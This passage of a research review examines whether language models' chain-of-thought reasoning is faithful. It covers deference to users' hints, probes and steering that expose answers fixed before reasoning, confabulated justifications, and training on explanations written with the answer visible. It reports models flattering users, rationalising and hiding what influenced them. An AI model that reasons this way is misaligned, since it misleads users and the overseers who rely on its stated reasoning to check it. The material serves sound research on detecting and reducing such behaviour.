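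Another control tested whether the models were trying to please the user. In some runs, the prompt explained that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's opinion influenced the answers about as much as when the user would see them, and separate checks showed that the models could distinguish the two cases. This is evidence against the models flattering a particular reader. But a model could have learned during training to agree with users, and continue to do so even when the user won't see the answer.

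Shapira and colleagues also suggested correct answers to questions that the models had got wrong. Across an even mix of helpful and harmful suggestions, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of those from users and 98% of those from credible sources, while Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that used only wrong suggestions from users, but it also ignored most of the correct suggestions.

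These experiments measure deference, since the models returned only an option letter. Detecting distortion requires reading the explanations. A model that writes "I would have chosen B, but the textbook gives A" is deferring openly. If it instead writes that the metal spoon has cooled further, it has changed its account of the physics, although the hint contained no information about physics.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) gives criteria for detecting such changes in models that reason about images. The reasoning counts as corrupted if, for example, the model misdescribes an image in a way that supports the user's belief, or reverses a correct conclusion without citing new visual evidence. Hedging after a correct conclusion does not count as rationalisation. The same approach should work for text, by checking whether the model's factual claims change when the prompt adds only someone's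 opinion.

The prompt also must not contain a good reason to change the answer. *Pander Score* (2026) describes a measure of deference that filters out prompts containing new evidence. It treats instructions separately from questions because a model that argues for a position on request may just be doing the task.

### Training models to ignore or disclose hints

Chua and colleagues tried to remove the effect through training. In bias-augmented consistency training, GPT-3.5 first reasons about a question without a hint. The researchers then add a hint suggesting a randomly chosen option, and train the model to produce its original reasoning in response. They don't need to know the right answer, because they are only training the model to reason the same way with and without the hint. As a control, they trained another copy on its own reasoning with no hints in the prompts.

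The table shows how many percentage points each manipulation added to the rate of biased answers on tasks not used in training. For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

| Manipulation | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Worked example gives a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
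| Wrong answer in the model's earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |

Training on users' suggestions reduced the effect of those suggestions by 86% and that of eight other manipulations by 37% on average. The training helped much less when GPT-3.5 had to explain an answer already in its own reply, or when the prompt contained an argument. Coherent biased reasoning on MMLU fell from 27.2% of responses to 15.1%. Accuracy without hints fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control did no better.

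The suggestions in training pointed to random options, so the model learned to treat them as worthless, which is a poor lesson if real users are often right. Shapira and colleagues found a similar problem with other remedies. Instructing models not to defer to users also made them less willing to accept claims from reliable sources. In two small open models, the researchers disabled 1,000 of the billions of weights, chosen because they supported deference. This reduced deference but also made the models less likely to accept correct answers from reliable sources.

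Another approach lets the hint influence the answer but trains the model to disclose it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) asked two 8-billion-parameter models questions with and without an added phrase, such as a teacher's opinion. Each model then saw its answer to the altered question and explained it. The explanation earned a reward if it mentioned a phrase that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. The explanations are answer-conditioned, but the reward depends on what influenced the answer, not on how well the explanation defends it.

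The main measure is the correlation between whether a phrase changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For users' hints, it rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama 3.1 and 0.607 for Qwen3. If half the hints change the answer and the model mentions half the hints, a correlation of 0.664 means about 83% of its explanations are right about whether the hint changed the answer. However, the paper gives the same two figures for a different kind of training, which only taught the models to predict whether a hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be an error.

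Training on one kind of phrase did not transfer well to another. After training on randomly inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.178 on users' hints, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues determined which phrases mattered. The models' answers may have shifted during training to match those labels, which would raise the score without improving disclosure. The reward depends on matching words, so a model could earn it by mentioning the teacher's opinion without stating that the opinion had changed its answer.

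## Answers the model holds before it writes any reasoning

A model can favour an answer even when the prompt suggests none. Asked about the two spoons, it may lean towards B by the time it has read the options, then write a paragraph about heat conduction that concludes B. If nothing in that paragraph could have changed the answer, it is a rationalisation of an answer that came from the model itself, even though it looks like inference because it comes first.

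### Reading the answer in advance

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to give a score. If the score predicts whether the model will eventually answer "yes", the activations already contained information about that answer.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built probes for five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered two-option questions on four tasks. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers applied the probes to the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything.

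To make a probe, the researchers averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new question's score depends on how closely its activations line up with that direction. AUROC is the chance that a question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no". The figures below are averages over the five models.

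| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 99.6% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 99.6% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 91.0% |
| Does the statement follow from the description? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 74.8% |

The probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly on the first two tasks, where reasoning hardly affected accuracy. They did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised accuracy by about ten points. This suggests that the models often worked out those answers as they wrote. The sports questions fit this pattern less closely, since reasoning also raised accuracy there but the probes still did well.

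Something similar happens with more than two options. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports that in models from three families, the last few tokens of each option and the separator after it encode how likely that option is to be correct. In the spoon question, a model could therefore estimate how likely B is to be correct before it processes C.

### Changing the answer by steering

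A probe may pick up something that predicts the answer without influencing it. To test for influence, researchers use activation steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the wrong answer on questions that the models had answered correctly. For comparison, they also pushed them by the same amount in random directions at right angles to the probe's.

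Steering often flipped the answer, and it did so more effectively than random pushes for every model and task. Random pushes also flipped some answers, but their flip rate levelled off at around 50%, as expected if the model could no longer follow the question and was guessing. The difference was clearest for the largest Gemma and Qwen models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

The models then had to justify wrong answers. In one case, steering a model towards "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi led it to write that he is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues use the term confabulation for false claims like this, which would support the answer if they were true. In another case, a model reasoned correctly that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, but still rejected the statement that they were.

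Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind the flipped answers, then drew a random sample of 200 classifications to check. In that sample, 24% of the responses contained false claims that supported the answer, 20% contained only true claims that did not support it, and 54% contained false claims that did not support it. The last group grew as the steering got stronger, so some of those responses probably reflect general damage to the model's reasoning. When GPT-5-mini classified the sampled responses again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label.

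The researchers kept steering the model until it had finished its answer, so steering may have changed the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. The limes example would make sense if steering had acted mostly on the last few words. The false claim about Messi's sport is better evidence that the favoured answer shapes the reasoning, because the claim came first and supported what followed.

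The method worked much less well on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length. The probe was considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms, where its AUROC was above 90%. Steering had a negligible effect even on that task, so a direction can predict an answer without having much influence on it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), however, found that steering an early signal could change a reasoning model's decision about whether to call a tool, such as an outside program. Probe readings taken before any visible thinking agreed with those taken at the end of it more than 80% of the time.

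### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a similar tendency in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's prior belief in each option by the probability the model assigned to the option's words when it had to answer immediately, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%.

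They measured the strength of the belief by its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For n options with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

If a model gives B in the spoon question a probability of 97% and each of the other three options 1%, the entropy is 0.12, which indicates a strong belief. The entropy is 0.68 if B gets 70% and the others get 10% each, and 1 if every option gets 25%.

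Wan and colleagues then examined separately how a model writes its reasoning and how it uses that reasoning to answer. Their main example was Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model strongly favoured one answer before reasoning, it tended to write less, devote more of its reasoning to the option it ended up supporting, and give fewer grounds for rejecting the others. Its reasoning was also more likely to reach the answer it had favoured at the start.

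These correlations don't necessarily indicate bias, since strong beliefs are often correct and easy questions need less discussion. The cases where Mistral was confidently wrong are more worrying, because reasoning seldom corrected it. Most of the errors in these cases arose while it was writing the reasoning, which it then followed about as reliably as on other questions. A mistaken belief therefore seems to cause errors mainly by changing the reasoning the model writes.

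To study the second stage more directly, the researchers gave one model reasoning written by another model. They used only questions where that reasoning contradicted the receiving model's initial answer and contained enough information to settle the question. The table shows how often the receiving model switched to the answer the reasoning supported.

| Dataset | Reasoning from | Answer from | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
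|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral | OLMo2 | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2 | Mistral | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social IQa | Mistral | OLMo2 | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social IQa | OLMo2 | Mistral | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

Both models followed the reasoning less often when their own beliefs were stronger. As with hints in the prompt, some resistance is reasonable, because the other model may be wrong. These figures measure agreement with the reasoning, not accuracy, so they can't show how much of the resistance was a mistake. Even with strong beliefs, the models switched in 38% to 51% of cases, so the early answer did not completely determine the final one.

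Wan and colleagues also suggest that confirmation bias explains why chain of thought helps with some tasks more than others. On CommonsenseQA, chain of thought lowered Mistral's accuracy from 71.1% to 69.0% but raised OLMo2's from 62.3% to 76.6%. OLMo2 had weaker beliefs, but it also started from a lower score and had more room to improve. The researchers then supplied the facts needed for StrategyQA questions, which should leave less room for biased recall. The gain from chain of thought rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

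### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

An early answer may not reflect any belief about the subject, since a model may just tend to answer "no" to certain kinds of question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for this by asking whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X. If a model answers "no" to both, one answer must be wrong unless X and Y are equal.

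One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered "no" again. It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126.

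Someone who saw only one of the conversations might find its argument convincing. Together, the conversations show that the model changed its standard for what counts as "south" and arrived at the same word both times.

The full test had 4,834 pairs covering topics such as the release dates of films and the lengths of books. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair if the model scored at least 50 percentage points higher on one version than the other and its errors fitted a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The flagged share was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

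The lowest rates may be mostly noise. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous despite extensive filtering, which could account for many of the flagged pairs in the models with those rates. Ambiguity is much less likely to account for GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.5%.

Rewording a question may also change which facts the model recalls. A model might give a film one release date in the first conversation and a different one in the second, then reason correctly from each. In the median model, 52% of flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts but no change of argument, so this could explain a large share of the cases. It doesn't explain the 18% in which the model cited the same facts both times but argued from them differently. The researchers also found that probes could partly detect the leaning towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began.

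More reasoning did not always help. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit from 1,024 to 64,000 reasoning tokens, the flagged share rose slightly. The model had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but under the higher one it made up reasons to answer "yes" or "no".

### Testing whether the reasoning is needed

If a model settles on an answer before it reasons, removing the reasoning should make little difference to the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests this by cutting off a chain of thought after each sentence and making the model answer at that point. If the answer stops changing early, the paper counts the rest of the reasoning as post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after reaching its conclusion.

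In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures can recognise rationalisation. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to write reasoning for puzzles whose correct answers were in the prompt. They trained a control model on the same reasoning without showing it the answers. The puzzles were not multiple-choice. In one, the model had to count the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate.

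They tried three measures, each of which compares the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the reasoning. For necessity, they remove the reasoning. For paraphrasability, they reword it, and for substantivity, they replace it with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. The formula for necessity is:

necessity = [ log p(answer with reasoning) − log p(answer without) ] / −[ log p(answer with reasoning) + log p(answer without) ]

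If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.1 without it, necessity is 0.91. If the probability is 0.9 either way, necessity is zero.

Of the three measures, only necessity detected the model trained with the answer shown. That model's necessity score fell during training relative to the control's. Liu and colleagues had expected no consistent pattern in the other two measures, which they designed to detect other problems, such as reasoning written in code.

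But this case was easy to detect because the researchers left the correct answer in the prompt when they removed the reasoning, so the model only had to copy it. The result confirms that the measure works when the prompt contains the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the measure can detect an answer the model has settled on internally. Low necessity can also mean that the question was easy.

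Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including the multiple-choice sets CommonsenseQA, ARC and MedQA, a medical test. For Claude Opus 4.6, deleting a sentence changed the answer less than 2% of the time on MedQA and no more than 15% of the time on any task. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra, the answer changed 69% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 67% on ARC. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed 24% of the time on MedQA and 74% to 88% on every other task.

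The o4-mini results look suspicious. When the task was to label film reviews positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed the model's answer 88.3% of the time. When Basu and Chakraborty gave it a single sentence of its reasoning, it returned to its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though random guessing would have succeeded about half the time. The altered prompts may often have led to replies with no usable label, which would count as changed answers.

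Low scores are also hard to interpret, because reasoning can contain more support than the answer needs. A response to the spoon question might say that both spoons are at room temperature, which rules out A, and that metal conducts heat faster, which supports B. A model could reach B from either statement alone, so deleting one would not change its answer, even if the model had used both.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that if there are k independent routes to an answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most one of them, so the share of necessary steps can't exceed 1/k. The share was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on film reviews, so they conclude that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number. But their inequality sets a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two routes are enough to make the share zero if each is sufficient alone.

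Their own results include a likely example. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got 2% of GSM8K's maths problems right without reasoning and 96% with it, so it clearly needed to reason. Yet deleting a step changed only about 1% of its answers. A later step in a calculation usually repeats the result of an earlier one, so the model can often do without any single step once the whole solution is written.

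### Checking an answer or defending it

A person who suspects that the answer is B can work through the problem, find no mistake and settle on B. This isn't rationalisation as defined here, because the reasoning could have changed the answer. A model may do the same, and a probe that detects B at both the start and the end can't distinguish this from rationalisation.

The probe may be detecting the model's understanding of the question rather than an answer. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies how models decide whether to intervene in a situation, used probes to identify which of five types of intervention was called for. The probes were correct 50.6% of the time before the reasoning began and 33.5% of the time at the end, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The early signal mostly reflected the model's understanding of the situation. Similarly, a probe on the anachronism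 task may detect that an iPhone does not belong at the Battle of Iwo Jima. Noticing that mismatch is nearly the same as having the answer, but it is also what a careful reader should do first.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked answers throughout the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used a more elaborate probe, which combines activations from many tokens, on four-option questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA. On MMLU, the probe could often identify the final answer long before another model reading the text could. On GPQA, the probe was much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the reasoning continued, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

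In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. On one question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. It might also be a check that found nothing wrong, though the second and third passes seem to have added little.

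Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's reading changed too. If the researchers had measured only the early part of this response, they would have seen a confident answer and might have concluded that the remaining reasoning had no effect on it.

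Changes of mind in the text were also more common when the probe was less certain. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or reported a realisation in 4.5% of steps in the less confident MMLU responses and 2.0% of steps in the 215 confident ones. This suggests that these changes of mind often reflect real uncertainty. However, the researchers found that neither the text nor the probe's reading consistently changed first, so it isn't clear which tends to cause the other.

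A better test of rationalisation is whether different reasoning would change the answer. Cox and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the models' correct reasoning with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer. On average, this changed 68% of answers about anachronisms but only 18% of answers about social acceptability. The probes had predicted the answers equally well on both tasks, so how early a probe can predict an answer is a poor guide to how easily different reasoning can change it.

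That experiment shows whether a model will follow a contrary argument that someone else supplies, but not whether it would write one itself. A model with strong confirmation bias might follow any reasoning it is given, yet only write reasoning that supports its first answer. The test therefore also has to start from a wrong early answer and let the model write its own reasoning.

Researchers could use steering to push a model towards a chosen wrong option just before it starts to reason, then stop steering so that it can't act directly on the final answer. They would also run the same questions with the same steering but no reasoning, to confirm that the steering makes the model choose that option. Suppose the model chooses it on 90 of 100 questions without reasoning. If it does so on only 15 with reasoning, the reasoning is correcting errors. If it still does so on 85 and invents facts to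 support its answers, the reasoning is mostly rationalisation.

Researchers can make a similar comparison without steering by using questions on which a model's early answer is wrong. Reasoning that works as a check should overturn wrong early answers much more often than right ones. If it overturns both at the same low rate, it is probably just justifying the first answer, and if that shared rate is high, the reasoning is unreliable.

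## Training on explanations written for known correct answers

If the fixed answer comes from a reliable answer key, the model never has to justify a wrong option. The developer already knows the answer and wants the explanation as training data, because written reasoning is much scarcer than answer keys. The method works if the trained model does better on new questions, which it must answer without a key.

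### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write its own training explanations. The name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". For CommonsenseQA, they began with ten worked examples and 9,741 training questions with known answers, then repeated this loop:

1. GPT-J reads the worked examples and writes an explanation and an answer for every training question.
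2. A program keeps the explanations that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question GPT-J got wrong, the program labels the correct option "CORRECT" in the prompt, and GPT-J tries again.
4. The program keeps the new explanations that reach the correct option and removes the label, as if GPT-J had found the answer unaided.
5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on everything the program kept. This copy writes the explanations in the next round.

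Zelikman and colleagues stopped when accuracy no longer improved. Most of the training explanations are answer-free, and only those written after the model gets a question wrong are answer-conditioned. They call this stage rationalization, following Rajani and colleagues. Without it, the model would learn nothing from the questions it can't yet answer. GPT-J never sees the labels during training, unlike the model that Liu and colleagues deliberately trained to rationalize.

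| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J trained on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without the labelled stage | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with the labelled stage | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The labelled stage added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, or about 45 of the 1,221 test questions. It added 9.0 points when the researchers left the worked examples out of the training prompts. It made almost no difference on GSM8K's maths problems, where it had little chance to help because it produced explanations for only 0.5% of the training questions.

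The stage also adds harder questions to the training set, which might have helped regardless of the quality of their explanations. Another way to add these questions is to sample more randomly until the model happens to reach the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues found that this made the model worse than leaving the failed questions out, because many of the lucky answers came with bad reasoning. Giving the model the answer therefore seems to be a better way to get usable explanations for hard questions.

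### What the filter checks

The program checks only whether an explanation ends at the right option. When the prompt doesn't give the answer, this test is weak but still informative, since a model guessing among five options passes it 20% of the time. GPT-J often failed the test even when the prompt labelled the right option, which should make passing almost trivial. It answered 78.2% of the training questions unaided, and the labelled stage yielded explanations for only another 8.5%, so it still failed on about six in ten of the questions it had first missed.

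Some poor explanations still got through. A common fault was to assert that an option had the property the question asked for, without saying why. For the spoon question, such an explanation might be: "The answer must be something that makes metal feel colder. Drawing heat out of the hand faster makes metal feel colder. So the answer is B." The same argument works just as well for A. Zelikman and colleagues expected this problem to be worse with two options, where guessing succeeds half the time, and left open how to filter out bad reasoning.

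The equation in the first section holds only roughly for real models, and a model that can see the right answer may write in a way it never would otherwise. If the equation held exactly, labelling the right option should do no harm. It would just replace sampling many explanations and keeping the successful ones, and would take less compute.

### Measuring dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues call this practice reverse chain-of-thought generation. They argue that it creates a mismatch, because the explanations are written from both the question and the answer, p(E|Q,A), but the trained model has to generate them from the question alone, p(E|Q). A writer who knows that B is right can go straight to heat conduction, while a model without the answer first has to consider whether the two spoons differ in temperature at all. Training on such explanations may lead the model to commit confidently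 to the first mechanism it generates.

They measure the writer's dependence on the answer in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the explanation. It ignores common words and words already in the question, and it gives rare words more weight:

lexical anchoring = Σ rarity(w) × min(count of w in E, count of w in A) / Σ rarity(w) × count of w in A

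Trajectory anchoring is the entropy measure from the first section, which shows how much seeing the answer helps to predict the explanation.

Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and measures how far the explanation gives the answer away. Let s be the average surprise per token of the answer, which is −log₂ of the token's probability:

probabilistic anchoring = [ s(A | Q) − s(A | Q, E) ] / s(A | Q)

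In the answer "It draws heat out of the hand faster", the distinctive words are "draws", "heat", "hand" and "faster". If they are equally rare and the explanation contains only "heat" and "hand", lexical anchoring is 50%. If the next token's entropy averages 1.5 bits without the answer in view and 1.2 bits with it, trajectory anchoring is 0.3 bits. If each token of the answer has a probability of 1/4 given the question (2 bits of surprise) and 1/2 after the explanation (1 bit), probabilistic anchoring is 50%.

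A high probabilistic score can reflect either a good argument or a leaked answer, because sound reasoning about heat conduction should also make B easier to predict. Trajectory anchoring is closest to the mismatch itself.

### Telling the writer to hide the answer

One remedy is to tell the model writing the explanations not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues tried a plain version of this instruction and a harsher one, which warned the model that it would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak. The table gives the scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a scale from 0 to 100, where explanations written without the answer set the low end.

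| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain, but hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Harsher warning to hide it | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Both instructions slightly reduced word overlap but raised trajectory anchoring by about 11%. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and have to keep the bear in mind to avoid it. A model told not to mention B may likewise have to keep track of B as it writes.

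The evidence that telling a model to hide the answer backfires is fairly thin. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose by only 2.4% under the plain instruction and 1.6% under the harsher one. An earlier version of the paper also seemed to show a rise on a different measure, but the researchers dropped that measure after the effect largely disappeared on recalibration. They haven't yet checked the model's internals for signs that it is monitoring the answer. It is safer to conclude that the instruction doesn't make the model's reasoning independent of the answer.

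### Skeleton-guided reasoning

Peng and colleagues' own remedy is structural skeleton-guided reasoning. The model first writes an outline in which each step has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "retrieve", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description of what to do. The description names an operation without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" and not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full explanation by following the outline. For the spoon question, the outline might be:

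- Plan: decide what could make one object feel colder than another.
- Retrieve: recall what happens to objects left in the same room.
- Infer: work out what each material does to the skin.
- Evaluate: compare the result with each option.

The outline would suit someone who didn't know the answer, and following it gives the writer a goal other than reaching B. But the writer sees the answer at both stages and can still use it.

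This lowered all three scores. The skeleton helped less in a more direct test, in which the researchers swapped the visible answer for another and had the model write the explanation again. A measure of how much the wording changed was 0.80 with the skeleton and 0.81 without it. Much of that change may come from ordinary variation between samples, but the explanations evidently still depended on the answer.

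In a distilled version, the researchers trained a large Qwen model to write skeletons and explanations in this format, then trained smaller models on its output. According to the paper's formulas, the smaller models also see the answer while they learn to write skeletons, which is odd because the method is meant to prepare them to work without the answer.

### Results on new tasks

Peng and colleagues trained models on explanations for 100,000 requests from a chatbot-comparison site, then tested them on tasks unlike those requests. These included GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and AIME 2025, which has 30 competition maths problems with whole-number answers.

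| Training explanations | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 58.1% | 70.0% | 64.1% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary, answer visible | 49.5% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 56.7% |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.0% | 35.0% | 60.1% | 52.5% |
| Harsher warning | 51.2% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 49.2% |
| Skeleton | 53.2% | 40.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Distilled skeleton | 56.6% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 59.2% |

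After training on ordinary explanations written with the answer visible, Qwen3-8B answered about 17 fewer questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, and its correct answers on AIME fell from 21 to 10. The distilled skeleton method recovered most of the loss on GPQA-Diamond but less than a third of the loss on AIME.

Seeing the answer may not have caused the drop. Peng and colleagues concede that their training data contained little like competition maths, and a model can lose a skill when it trains on other things. To separate the two causes, they would have needed to train a model on explanations written without the answer, for the same requests, and give it the same two tests, but they do not report doing this.

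The shortage of maths can't explain the differences between the trained models, since all of them learned from similar requests. But the prompted skeleton beat ordinary explanations by only about seven questions on GPQA-Diamond, which could be chance. The distilled version did better, though some of its lead may come from better source material, because its teacher had learned from reasoning by another model, Qwen3-Max.

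The researchers made the missing comparison on a different test, ArenaHard, in which another model judges replies to open-ended requests. With 16,000 training examples, ordinary answer-free reasoning scored 45.2, or 46.7 when the writer produced three attempts and kept the best. Answer-visible explanations scored 44.0, the skeleton method 48.2 and its distilled version 55.1. In a repeat with a different teacher and judge, answer-visible explanations scored 2.4 points lower than answer-free ones. Seeing the answer therefore seems to have done some harm even on familiar kinds of request, but far less than one might infer from the AIME figures.

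### Training and testing on maths

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) largely avoid the problem of mismatched subjects, because their training data and tests were both maths. They used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy on 800 correct responses that the model had written unaided, and another on 800 correct responses it had written when given a full solution.

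| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written unaided | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Every training response was correct, so a filter like STaR's would have kept them all. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of expressed doubt. On a set of hard problems, they counted uses of ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The model used them 182.5 times per response without the solution and 8.8 times with it. Such words often appear where a model detects a mistake, and a model that has the solution makes few mistakes.

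Responses written with the solution were also about seven times shorter, so learning to write less may have lowered the trained model's accuracy. In a separate experiment, the researchers penalised the ten words directly during another kind of training. Accuracy fell, though less than when the model learned from a copy that could see the solution. The responses became shorter here too, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing less.

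The damage may also be smaller when the writer sees less. When the researchers removed the long reasoning from the full solution and left only the short write-up it had produced, the model used words of doubt 159.8 times per response, nearly as often as when unaided. STaR shows the writer even less, only a label on one option, which may partly explain why it improved accuracy.

### Training on explanations in general

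Explanations can make poor training material even if the model that wrote them never saw the correct answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with explanations before the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, with up to ten attempts per question, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer. This method resembles STaR without the stage in which the model is shown the correct answer.

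Adding explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems, and by less on ARC's multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell on tasks such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases, which may need little reasoning. The result held when the researchers changed the model, the prompts and the writer of the explanations.

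Zhu and colleagues fitted a line relating the gain from explanations to a model's accuracy after training on answers alone. As published, the formula predicts a gain on every task, so it seems to lack a minus sign. With the sign restored, explanations should help when that accuracy is below about 84% and hurt when it is above. CommonsenseQA fits this rule, since GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone and STaR improved on that score. So a fall in accuracy after training on explanations written with the answer visible doesn't show that seeing the answer caused the fall. Showing that requires a comparison with explanations written without the answer, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

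### Self-distillation with a visible answer

A newer method uses the answer without having anyone write an explanation for it. In on-policy self-distillation, introduced by Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, two copies of one model act as student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes a response. The teacher sees the question and a reference solution, and at each point in the student's response it computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

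average over t of KL( p(next token | Q, solution, E up to t) ‖ p(next token | Q, E up to t) )

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the student has written "Both spoons are at" and gives "room" a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives it 80%. Training raises the student's figure. The student learns on its own answer-free text, including its mistakes, which removes part of the mismatch. But the teacher's probabilities still depend on a solution the student won't have later.

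Zhao and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on competition maths. The figures are averages over three competitions.

| Model | Before training | Trained on written solutions | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

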